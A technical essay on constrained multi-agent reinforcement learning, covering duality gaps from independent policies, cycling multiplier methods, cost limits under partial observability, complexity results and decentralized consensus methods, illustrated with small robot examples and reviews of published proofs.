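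Altman's work already contained this result, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for continuous states and actions. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. Reward and cost are linear in these shares, and the set of possible shares is convex. The proof also needs Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly within every limit.

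### Two robots that should take turns

Now suppose that in each run two robots, A and B, each either go or wait. The team earns 1 if exactly one of them goes and nothing otherwise. Going costs a robot 1, and each robot's expected cost may be at most 0.5. If A goes with probability $p$ and B independently with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=p+q-2pq,$$

and the limits require $p\le\tfrac12$ and $q\le\tfrac12$. Raising $p$ changes the reward at a rate of $1-2q$, which is never negative within the limits, so A may as well go half the time. The reward is then $\tfrac12+q-q=\tfrac12$, whatever B does. Independent policies can therefore earn at most 0.5. With a shared coin flip to decide who goes, the robots would earn 1 and each would have an expected cost of exactly 0.5.

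Checking the four deterministic combinations is enough to find the bound, because the Lagrangian is linear in each robot's probability when the other's is fixed.

| A | B | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | $\tfrac12\lambda_A+\tfrac12\lambda_B$ |
| Goes | Waits | $1-\tfrac12\lambda_A+\tfrac12\lambda_B$ |
| Waits | Goes | $1+\tfrac12\lambda_A-\tfrac12\lambda_B$ |
| Goes | Goes | $-\tfrac12\lambda_A-\tfrac12\lambda_B$ |

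The better of the two middle rows always has a value of at least 1, so no multipliers can bring the bound below 1. Equal multipliers between 0 and 1 bring it to exactly 1, which leaves a gap of 0.5.

That is also the amount the shared coin adds to the reward. With the multipliers fixed, the team is maximising a single number, which a deterministic joint policy can always do, so the bound is the same with or without a coin. A team with shared randomness can reach the bound because it can mix whole joint policies, as a single agent does. If the team has finitely many deterministic joint policies to choose from, the duality gap therefore equals the reward that shared randomness adds. With $K$ limits, a mixture of at most $K+1$ joint policies is enough to reach the bound.

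The gap also depends on how the designer sets the limits. It arises when each robot has its own limit of 0.5. If the two robots instead shared a limit of 1 on their total cost, A could always go, the team would earn 1 and there would be no gap.

### What the multiplier updates do

Suppose a multiplier method starts with both multipliers at zero and a step size of 0.1, finds the best joint policy in every round, and breaks the initial tie in favour of A.

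| Round | $\lambda_A$ | $\lambda_B$ | Who goes | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 |

The method never converges. Each robot's cost averages 0.5 over the rounds, so a chart of average costs would show every robot within its limit. But in every round one robot has twice its permitted cost, so the final policy breaks a limit no matter when training stops.

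Robots that learn one at a time, as in MAPPO-Lagrangian, would switch less often. While B waits, going is worth 1 to the team, so A keeps going and stays over its limit until its multiplier exceeds 1, which takes about twenty rounds at this step size.

The single-agent remedy, using the policy of a random past round, works here only if both robots pick the same round. If they pick separately, each robot goes half the time, independently of the other, and the reward falls from 1 to 0.5. In this example the robots still stay within their limits, because each robot's cost depends only on its own action. But if there were also a limit of 10% on runs in which both go, picking rounds separately would break it, because both robots would go in 25% of runs. This would happen even though every round of training met the limit.

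### Seeds and timetables

The shared coin can be a list of random bits that both robots store in advance. In run $k$, A goes if bit $k$ is 1 and B goes if it is 0. An unpredictable signal that both robots observe would work just as well, even if it had nothing to do with the task.

A timetable in which A goes in odd runs and B in even runs gives the same long-run averages without any randomness. But it fixes in advance which robot has a cost of 1 in each run, so it doesn't meet a limit on the expected cost of each run.

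If one robot misses a run and its count slips by one, robots following the alternating timetable both go in one run and both wait in the next, so the team earns nothing. With random bits, the same slip makes the robots' choices independent, and the team still earns 0.5 on average.

If a run has many steps, the robots can instead take turns within it. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5, A could go at the first step and B at every later one. The first step has a weight of 1, and the weights of the later steps add up to $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$, so the two robots share the discounted cost equally. An equal split exists for any discount factor of at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the first step has more than half of the total weight, so no timetable can divide it equally.

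### The product constraint

Chen and colleagues worked out what independence does to the general problem. With one agent, finding the best occupation measure under cost limits is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Independent policies add a condition on products of probabilities. For the two robots, it is

$$P(\text{both go})\times P(\text{both wait})=P(\text{only A goes})\times P(\text{only B goes}).$$

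Taking turns by coin flip violates this condition, because the left side is 0 and the right side is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12$. Chen and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for problems with such quadratic equations. Without cost limits, the condition doesn't lower the best achievable reward, because deterministic joint policies satisfy it.

They prove that the gap can be positive with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.5. The team earns 1 whenever the choices match. One safety score counts the steps on which both choose 0, another counts those on which both choose 1, and each discounted score must be at least $\tfrac18$. Under the best independent policies, each agent chooses 0 with the same probability, either $\tfrac14$ or $\tfrac34$, and the team earns a discounted total of $\tfrac54$. The bound is 2, so the gap is $\tfrac34$.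 Both agents know the only state, so the gap comes entirely from independent choice, not from partial views.

The gap also arises because Chen and colleagues consider only policies that react to the current state and ignore the time. If the agents could count steps, they could both choose 1 at the fourth step, whose weight is $(\tfrac12)^3=\tfrac18$, and both choose 0 at all the others. This would meet both requirements and earn the full 2. Policies that vary over time can therefore close some gaps without shared randomness, but they don't help agents that choose only once.

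The gap persists with neural networks, and the agents' separate approximation errors can add up, according to *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), which covers agents that agree on multipliers by communicating over a network. If each of twenty robots can match any policy to within 0.01, their joint policy may be off by up to 0.2.

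Chen and colleagues also give a guarantee for a multiplier method that solves the team's problem almost exactly in every round and then outputs the policy from a randomly chosen round. The expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The expected violation, weighted by the largest multipliers the method allows, is at most $2\Delta$ plus a similar shrinking term. If the gap $\Delta$ is positive, violations may therefore remain however long training continues.

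The violation bound is too strong as stated. It adds up the excess in each round without letting slack in other rounds offset it, so with a zero gap that excess would have to vanish. In the two-route example the gap is zero, yet about a quarter of the rounds use the fast route and exceed the limit by 0.75, however long training lasts. The bound also fails on Chen and colleagues' example, where the weighted violation stays at about 1.83 while the bound falls towards 1.5. The proof uses a different comparison multiplier for each round, but the inequality it relies on requires the same one throughout. With a fixed multiplier, the proof limits only how far the average over all rounds exceeds the limit. The alternating robots stay within their limits on average, even though one or the other breaks its limit every time.

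### A method without multipliers

To avoid the duality gap, Chen and colleagues propose a method without multipliers. Each round, it checks the safety scores in random order. If it finds one that is too low, all agents update their policies to raise that score. Otherwise, they update to raise the reward. To update, each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value, given the others' current policies.

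This works well on the example with the gap of $\tfrac34$. From five starting points, the agents came close to the best independent policy and stayed feasible after about 2,500 rounds. The multiplier method jumped back and forth between "both choose 0" and "both choose 1", neither of which is feasible.

The new method's error depends on the advantage gap, the largest difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the advantages of the agents' separate actions. The gap is large when an action is good only in combination with another agent's action, which is common in tasks that need coordination.

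In a second example, the team earns 1 only if both agents choose 0, and a single safety score counts the steps on which their choices match. That score must reach at least 1.8 out of 2. Always choosing 0 is best for both reward and safety, and the multiplier method finds this policy in one round. But if the two agents' probabilities of choosing 0 initially add up to 1, the method without multipliers never finds a feasible policy. The agent that usually chooses 0 learns to choose 1 more often, while its partner, which usually chooses 1, learns to choose 0 more often. At best, both probabilities reach one half, where the safety score is 1 and neither agent can raise it alone.

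This failure depends on an exact balance, which noise in ordinary training would probably upset. But the most natural starting point, where both agents choose at random with equal probabilities, is balanced.

### Agents with their own objectives

Multipliers can also fail when agents don't share a reward. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) studies games that have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward does whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Teams with a shared reward are a special case. Alatur and colleagues prove that some of these games have a positive duality gap, again because the best joint policy may not split into independent parts.

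One alternative starts from a feasible policy. In each round, every agent finds its best policy within the limits, assuming the others keep their current policies, and only the agent with the most to gain switches. Each agent then faces a single-agent problem, which has no duality gap, so it can use a multiplier method that returns a feasible policy. For $n$ agents and episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, after at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone within the limits.

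Such a stable result is a Nash equilibrium, which may not be the best one. Two robots that would both gain by moving to another aisle together may stay where they are because neither gains by moving alone. The agents also need a feasible starting policy and a way to agree on who switches. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) proves that agents can reach an approximate equilibrium by learning independently.

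Alatur and colleagues tested their method on a four-by-four grid where two agents travel from the same corner to a target and must keep their probability of colliding at or below 0.1. One agent learned to follow a fixed route, and the other learned to take a colliding route 10% of the time and a different one otherwise. Solving the multiplier problem directly could instead return a policy under which the agents always collide. This failure may not come from a duality gap, because only one agent randomises in the feasible solution, and it can do so independently of the other. Several policies may instead have scored equally well under the multipliers, including some that break the collision limit.

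### A theorem that conflicts with the example

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, reach the opposite conclusion, stating that the gap is zero for teams whose members each act on their own history of observations. They stress that the agents have no common randomness. The theorem, which also appears in their shorter 2023 paper, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, covers teams with finitely many actions, countably many possible observations and bounded costs.

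Khan and Subramanian allow policies that depend on time, so a timetable closes the gap of $\tfrac34$ in the earlier example. The two robots that each go or wait are a better test of the theorem. They fit the model if each robot chooses once and the environment then moves to a state with no further rewards or costs. A timetable can't help here, because the robots make only one decision and observe nothing useful. All the theorem's conditions hold. Slater's condition holds because both robots could wait and stay well below their limits. Yet the best independent policies earn 0.5 and the bound is 1, so the theorem cannot be right as stated.

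The error is in a step about convexity. Khan and Subramanian let each agent independently draw its whole policy at random at the start of a run. They then apply a minimax theorem to swap the order of the minimum and the maximum. The theorem requires the set of these policy mixtures to be convex, and the Lagrangian, which they write as a cost to minimise, to be convex on that set.

There are two ways to average two such mixtures, and each breaks one of the requirements. The first averages the joint probabilities of "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes", which produces turn-taking. The Lagrangian behaves as required under this averaging, but the average lies outside the set because separate draws cannot produce turn-taking. The second averages each robot's probabilities separately, so each robot goes half the time. This average stays inside the set, but the Lagrangian is not convex under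 it. With both multipliers at zero, each original policy has a value of $-1$, while their midpoint has a value of $-0.5$, which is above their average of $-1$.

Both papers contain this step. The rest of the argument seems to support a weaker theorem, because the set of all joint mixtures, including correlated ones, is convex. The gap would then be zero for teams with partial views that share a random draw at the start of each run. The longer paper also presents a multiplier method with central training and local execution, which would need the same shared randomness for the weaker theorem to justify it.

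### Letting the multipliers cycle

A zero duality gap doesn't guarantee that a multiplier method will end with a feasible policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that recovering the best policy can be hard even when the best multiplier is known. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one robot that has to cover two areas. The best multipliers give both areas equal weight, so the robot does just as well by staying in one area forever as by dividing its time.

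One solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training. Each robot's policy takes its own state and the current multipliers as inputs, and is trained to handle any values the multipliers may take. During operation, the multiplier for a neglected area rises until a robot goes there, then falls. The robots keep switching between policies that together meet every requirement, so they don't need to find a single policy that meets them all.

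In the example of the two robots that go or wait, this makes the endless alternation a solution. The robots can tell from the multipliers whose turn it is, and both meet their limits on average over time. Since nothing in that example is random, each robot could compute the whole sequence of turns in advance.

In a real environment, the multipliers depend on what happens, so robots that see only their own state have to exchange some information. Agorio and colleagues have the robots pass on single-bit messages whenever a link is available, which happens at random. Each robot keeps its own estimate of the multipliers, and the update shrinks old values slightly so that errors from delayed messages stay bounded. The long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1, up to an error that the designer can make as small as desired.

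In simulation, five robots patrolled six regions and met the requirements in every run. The guarantee covers only these requirements, since the problem includes no separate reward to maximise. It also allows a region to go unvisited for a while, which is acceptable for a patrol but not for a limit that must hold at every step.

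## What a limited view does to an agent's limit

The duality gap can appear even when every agent sees the full state. Hiding part of the state adds other difficulties and raises three separate questions about a cost limit: whether any feasible policy exists that uses only what each agent observes, whether training finds such a policy, and whether that policy stays feasible after deployment. The answers can differ even for a single robot.

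### A crossing the robot cannot see

Suppose a robot comes to a crossing that another vehicle blocks on 10% of trips. Crossing earns a reward of 1, even if the robot collides, and each collision has a cost of 1. The average cost per trip may be at most 0.05. A robot with a working camera can cross whenever the way is clear, which earns an average of 0.9 per trip with no collisions. A robot without one can only choose how often to cross. If it crosses on half of its trips, it earns an average of 0.5 per trip and its expected cost is 0.05.

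A feasible policy therefore exists for the blind robot, but training may produce one that exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot learns to cross unless its camera reports an obstacle, and then works with a camera that reports nothing. It will cross on every trip, at a cost of 0.1, twice the limit.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, crosses only when clear | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sighted, also crosses half the time when blocked | 0.95 | 0.05 |
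| Blind, crosses half the time | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Blind, crosses as often as the cautious sighted robot | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Sighted robot's rule, used blind | 1 | 0.1 |

A blocked crossing and a clear one look the same to the blind robot, so it has to treat them the same way. With a limit of zero, it can never cross. Waiting forever is still feasible, so it is often more useful to ask how much reward the feasible policies can earn than whether one exists.

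The blind robot also depends on the traffic staying as it was in training. If vehicles start to block the crossing on 20% of trips, its cost doubles to 0.1. The cautious sighted robot waits more often and still has no collisions.

### Limits on what the agent expects

The standard model for one agent in this position is the constrained partially observable Markov decision process (constrained POMDP). It is a constrained Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe how the agent can condense everything it has observed and done into a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

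$$b'(s')\;\propto\;Z(o\,|\,s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\,|\,s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$, and $Z$ is the probability of the observation. The expected cost of an action is an average over the states that the agent considers possible,

$$c(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a),$$

and the expected discounted total of these costs has to stay within the limit.

Suppose the robot's camera detects 80% of blocked crossings and never gives a false alarm. When it detects no blockage, the chance that the crossing is blocked falls from 10% to about 2.2%. If the robot crosses whenever the camera detects no blockage, its expected reward is 0.92 and its expected cost is 0.02, which is within the limit of 0.05. A limit of zero would still rule out crossing.

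A policy can meet this kind of limit on average even if the agent sometimes takes actions that it expects to exceed the limit. Ho and colleagues describe a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks cause damage of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected damage there rises to 8. The best policy still sends the rover in, because the expected damage is only 2 when the sensor reports no rocks, and the two cases average out to 5.

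Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit again after every observation. Whatever the agent has seen, the expected cost of its past actions plus the expected cost of its future ones must stay within the original limit. The rover would have to avoid tunnel A after a report of rocks. It could still enter after a favourable report and hit rocks 20% of the time, because the rule prevents only violations the agent can foresee.

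### What memory can restore

Memory helps when earlier observations contain information that the latest one lacks. If the robot at the crossing looks twice and the camera's errors are independent, it misses only 4% of blocked crossings, and its expected cost falls from 0.02 to 0.004. If dirt on the lens causes both errors, the second look adds no information.

Agents can also remember a plan. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives an example of two agents that cannot see each other but know where both start. No rule based on their current observations can keep them safe, because those observations never change. They can still reach their targets without colliding by following a sequence of moves fixed in advance.

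An agent can keep count of a cost only if it can detect it. Suppose the robot may have at most five collisions in every hundred trips. If it detects each collision, it can stop crossing after the fifth and never exceed the limit. If it can't, the best it can do is cross on a fixed number of trips. Crossing on fifty gives five collisions on average, but more than five in about 38% of cases. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) keeps the agent within its budget by adding the total used so far to the state. That works for a budget on actions, because the agent can know how much each action uses, but not for harm that its observations don't reveal.

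Learning agents usually need a compact form of memory because the full history keeps growing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress past camera images and actions into an internal state. Their method, Safe SLAC, met a safety limit of 25 per episode on nearly all of six simulated tasks. In one task, the robot had to push a box that blocked its camera. It stayed within the limit but made little progress.

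Hogewind and colleagues also found that the cost critic's estimates were too biased to set the multiplier, and they attributed the bias partly to the limited view. They instead used the measured cost of each training episode, which is available even if the agent cannot observe it, as long as the simulator records it. In later tests reported in *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Safe SLAC failed on the box task and one other, and considerably exceeded cost limits.

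### A measurement with one agent

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reward an agent with a cost limit loses when it sees only part of its environment. The agent must cross a seven-by-seven grid without seeing its position. At each step it receives one of five signals (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal), and 10% of the time the signal is random. Its moves are also random 30% of the time. It earns a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. Its expected total cost, with a discount factor of 0.9, may be at most about 0.692.

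The table shows the results of planning with full knowledge of the environment's probabilities. The figures for an agent that receives only signals are close approximations.

| What the agent sees | Cost limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact position | 0.692 | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Signals only | 0.692 | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Signals only | None | 3.898 | 1.302 |

The agent with the limited view can therefore stay within its limit, but it earns about 18% less reward than the best policy with a full view. Even without a limit, and at nearly twice the permitted cost, it earns less than the agent with a full view does within the limit. In the plots, the policy based on signals tends to keep to the edge of the grid when the agent is in certain unsafe cells, while the agent with a full view uses the central corridor.

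Learning such a policy is harder. Zaccaria and colleagues use a primal-dual method that treats the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as the state. The table gives averages over 10,000 training rounds.

| Past steps remembered | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Remembering past steps raised the reward and brought the average cost closer to the limit, but even with four past steps the cost was still about a third above it. Noisy estimates cannot explain this, because the method used exact values computed in the shortened-memory model. The averages include early rounds, so the later policies may have been better. Training with a stricter limit also lowered the cost, but it reduced the reward somewhat.

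The theory behind the method assumes that old information fades. If two agents hold different beliefs, and then take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction $\kappa$. Under that assumption, forgetting everything before the last $l$ steps changes the expected reward or cost by at most

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^{l}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}.$$

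At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.5$, a memory of four steps gives a bound of 12.5, which is useless because the total cost cannot exceed 10. Getting the bound below 0.1 requires a memory of eleven steps. With five signals and four actions, there are then about $10^{15}$ possible memories, and the method stores a separate rule for each. The assumption also excludes some ordinary situations, such as a robot that learns at the start which of two identical-looking aisles is closed and may never observe that information again.

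Zaccaria and colleagues prove that the average cost over $K$ training rounds exceeds the limit by at most a combination of this forgetting error, the error in the value estimates and a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$. They point out that this bound guarantees nothing about any single round or the final policy.

### Training with more sight than the agent will have

A simulator can supply the information that the agent lacks, but the results depend on which part of the training uses it. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of using this information to train single robots with cameras. In one, a teacher that saw the hidden state learned the task first, and a student with only the camera then copied it. The student performed much worse, possibly because it could not see what the teacher was responding to. In the crossing example, a blind student that crosses as often as its sighted teacher,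 on 90% of trips, has a cost of 0.09.

PIGDreamer gives the hidden state to the critics and to a second model of the environment, but the policy uses only camera input. It also trains the policy's memory to resemble one that includes the hidden information. The agents met their limits with costs close to zero. Most of the improvement came from training the memory, and better critics alone helped only a little.

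Huang and colleagues also argue that agents trained without the extra information underestimate risk, but their theorem does not establish this. It compares the agent with one that picks the best action in each hidden state, which requires seeing that state. If the penalty for a collision is 20 points, the theorem's formula values the crossing at 0.9, because a robot that saw the hidden state would wait whenever the crossing was blocked. Without seeing it, the robot can do no better than 0, by never crossing. When applied to costs, the formula assumes that the agent takes the highest-cost action in every state, so it describes an agent that seeks out harm. The experiments are better evidence because their critics estimate the cost of the policy the agent actually follows.

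### What several agents add

The vehicle that blocks the crossing may be another robot that is also learning. If its new route blocks the crossing on 20% of trips, the blind robot has to cut its crossings from half of its trips to a quarter to stay within its limit. That change may in turn affect what the other robot learns. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) lists this shifting environment among the main obstacles to learning good team policies.

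Each agent also has to consider what the others have seen. Suppose two robots carry a load and meet an obstacle on 10% of trips. Each robot's sensor detects it 80% of the time, independently of the other's. If only one robot stops, the load falls, and if neither stops, the load hits the obstacle. Either accident costs 1. If the robots share their readings, they fail only when both sensors miss the obstacle, at an expected cost of 0.004 per trip. If each stops only when its own sensor detects the obstacle, the expected cost is 0.036. Sharing readings therefore keeps the robots well within a limit of 0.01, which they exceed more than threefold when each relies on its own sensor.

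Agents that share all their observations can keep one common belief. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models the cases between full sharing and none, where communication is intermittent and the agents' actions can affect when it returns.

Khan and Subramanian describe planning without sharing through an imaginary coordinator that knows only what all the agents know in common. It does not see the state of the environment or any agent's private history. It cannot choose actions itself, so it gives each agent a rule for turning any private history into an action. With five possible observations and four actions, an agent has 25 possible histories after two observations, so the coordinator has $4^{25}$, or about $10^{15}$, deterministic rules to choose from for that agent alone. Cost limits enlarge the choice further because the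 best rules may be random.

### How hard it is to find a feasible policy

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that exact planning is NEXP-complete for a team of two or more agents without cost limits. The problem is to decide whether any set of local policies earns at least a given reward over a fixed number of steps.

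NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A problem is NEXP-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. No algorithm can solve all cases of an NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take the doubly exponential time mentioned earlier, on the order of $2^{2^{n}}$ steps. For $n=10$, that number has 309 digits. Exponential time is enough for a single agent with a partial view.

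The proof also applies to cost limits. It uses the puzzle of covering a large square grid with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its position without knowing the other's. The team is penalised if the agents name different tiles for the same position, if they name tiles that do not match for neighbouring positions, or if the tile in the corner is wrong. For a grid with 1,024 positions on each side, one round takes about forty steps, but each agent needs a tile for more than a million positions.

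The agents can avoid every penalty only if the puzzle has a solution. If we treat the penalty as a cost and set the limit to zero, even deciding whether any set of local policies is feasible is therefore as hard as any problem in NEXP.

This means that no fast learning method is likely to find a feasible policy in every case where one exists, because running such a method in a simulator would solve the planning problem. When training ends with the agents over their limit, it may also be impractical to find out whether a feasible policy exists. Yang and Yoshida tested their method with three agents on a four-by-four grid, where each agent could see one cell in each direction. In 41% of runs, the method could not offer every agent an action that was sure to avoid a collision. A more cautious version, which mostly kept the agents where they were, never failed in this way, but all three agents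 reached their targets in fewer than 1% of runs.

If the task has no fixed end, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method for finding, in finite time, a policy whose reward is as close to the best as the designer wants. With a safety limit, being close may not be enough, because a policy slightly over the limit is still infeasible.

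These results concern the worst cases, and practical problems may be much easier. Bhustali and colleagues trained agents to inspect and repair the four parts of a simulated system, and compared them with a near-optimal central plan. When the system needed all four parts to work, the agents did only 0.3% worse on average. When it needed only one, they had to coordinate which parts to maintain, and they did 10.3% worse. The best algorithm was only 6.3% worse, so part of the gap came from training rather than from the agents' limited information. The tests penalized system failures but set no limit on them.

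Planning is also easier when the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent affects another's observations or movement. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is then NP-complete, which is still hard but far easier than NEXP-complete. Robots that can block each other do not meet these conditions.

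## Learning to respect limits with only neighbours' information

A central trainer needs every agent's observations, rewards and costs, but sometimes nobody can collect them all. The robots in a warehouse may belong to companies that keep their accident records private, or a network may have too many agents for one computer to handle. The agents then have to learn by exchanging messages with their neighbours, the agents they are directly linked to.

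To improve its policy, an agent should consider how its actions affect the team's reward and every agent's cost, with each cost weighted by its own multiplier. It cannot do this without information from the other agents. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) considers controllers that share nothing during or after training, and notes that such approaches lack convergence guarantees. In each of the methods below, the agents exchange some information, and the method has some kind of guarantee.

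### Averaging with neighbours

Most of these methods spread information by repeated averaging. Suppose robots A, B and C hold the numbers 0, 0 and 6, and that A and C can each communicate only with B. In each round, A and C take two thirds of their own number plus one third of B's, while B takes the plain average of all three. The numbers become 0, 2 and 4, then about 0.7, 2 and 3.3, and they all approach 2, the team's average, because these weights never change it. A and C therefore both learn the average without communicating directly.

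*Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces Safe Dec-PG, a method based on this idea. Every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, but only its own rewards, costs and limits. The agents try to maximise their average reward while each stays within its own limits. Whether an agent stays within them depends on what all the agents do.

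Each agent $i$ keeps a copy $\theta_i$ of the whole team's policy parameters and a tracker $\vartheta_i$, which is meant to follow the team's average gradient. In every iteration, it averages its copy with its neighbours' copies and takes a step of size $\beta$ along its tracker:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\sum_j W_{ij}\,\theta_j-\beta\,\vartheta_i$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. The agent then averages the trackers in the same way and adds the latest change in its own gradient, which it estimates from recorded runs. Each agent adjusts its own multipliers and keeps them private.

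Safe Dec-PG requires agents to exchange large messages. In a test, five agents had to reach their own landmarks while keeping their distance from one another. Each policy was a network with about 1,000 parameters, so an agent had to send each neighbour about 10,000 numbers per iteration, half for the policies and half for the tracker. Safe Dec-PG achieved much higher safety scores than a decentralised method that ignored safety, and similar rewards. But Lu and colleagues plot the team's average safety score, which doesn't show whether every agent met its own limit.

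### Why a stationary point can break a limit

The theorem for Safe Dec-PG shows how quickly training approaches the conditions for a stationary point: all the copies agree, no small change to the policies improves the Lagrangian at the current multipliers, and the multiplier updates leave every multiplier unchanged. The expected distance from these conditions at a randomly chosen iteration shrinks as training goes on, and halving it takes about sixteen times as many iterations.

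The condition on the multipliers may not guarantee that the limits hold, because the theorem assumes a cap on the multipliers. A multiplier rises when its agent exceeds the limit, but it cannot rise past the cap.

Suppose two robots regularly meet head-on in an aisle. If both keep right, they always pass safely. If both keep left, a pillar narrows the aisle and they collide on 20% of passes. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they always collide. The limit is 10%, and both robots have learned to keep left. If either robot starts to keep right slightly more often, collisions increase, so no small change helps. The multipliers rise to their caps and stay there. The robots are at a stationary point with twice the permitted collision rate, even though they would never collide if both kept right. Raising the caps would not help, because it would also raise the penalty on the first steps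 towards keeping right.

If every multiplier is below its cap at an exact stationary point, every limit holds. A multiplier stuck at its cap is therefore a sign that a limit may be violated, but the agent can't tell whether the team has missed a feasible policy or none exists.

### Agreeing on a multiplier

In Safe Dec-PG, each limit belongs to one agent, which can keep the multiplier to itself. A limit on the team's average cost needs one multiplier for everyone, and no agent knows the team's cost. Ali Kahe and Hamed Kebriaei address this case in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the shared multiplier. At every step, the agent averages its estimate with its neighbours' and adjusts the result by its own cost:

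$$\lambda_i\leftarrow P\Big[\sum_j W_{ij}\,\lambda_j+\beta\,(\hat C_i-d)\Big]$$

Here $\hat C_i$ is the agent's running average of its own cost, $d$ is the limit on the team's average, and $P$ keeps the estimate within a permitted range.

Take the three robots with costs of 5, 5 and 50 and a limit of 25 on their average. At a step size of 0.01, the first two lower their estimates by 0.2 each and the third raises its estimate by 0.25. On average the estimates fall by 0.05, which is exactly the change that a central trainer would make for a team average of 20. (If an estimate is already near zero, the range cuts off part of its fall.)

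The agents also average their critics' weights at every step, so each critic learns about the whole team's rewards and costs. They keep their policies private, but each agent still has to see the full state and everyone's actions.

Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the differences between the estimates vanish with probability 1 if the critics learn fastest and the multipliers slowest. They also show that the limit holds if the agreed multiplier settles strictly inside its range, because the average update would keep moving the multiplier if the limit were violated. As in Safe Dec-PG, there is no such guarantee if the multiplier is stuck at its cap.

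The proof that the multiplier converges also assumes that, for each multiplier, the policies converge to a single point that moves continuously as the multiplier changes. The example of the robot with fast and slow routes violates this assumption, because the robot's best policy jumps from one route to the other at a multiplier of 4. Any duality gap also remains. The paper bounds the resulting loss, but the bound is uninformative because it is never below 1 and all costs lie between 0 and 1.

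In the test, five simulated firms chose how much to produce under a shared limit on the market price. One firm's share of the constrained cost was always zero, so on its own it would never have raised its multiplier. The five firms' estimates of the multiplier still converged to the same value, and the team's excess over the limit stayed near zero. The test did not compare the method with any others.

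### Exchanging multipliers after training

In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) train each agent separately. Each policy takes the current multiplier as an input, as the patrol robots' policies did. The agents communicate only during operation, when each sends its multiplier, a single number, to its neighbours at every step.

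This method works for agents that do not affect one another's states and whose rewards and costs add up, such as buildings that share a power supply. These problems have no duality gap because each agent can mix its own policies without coordinating with the others. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say the method does not cover traffic congestion or robots in a shared workspace. They prove a bound on how far the team can exceed its limit. The bound shrinks as the agents average more often or have more links, and it requires each agent's cost to change smoothly with its multiplier.

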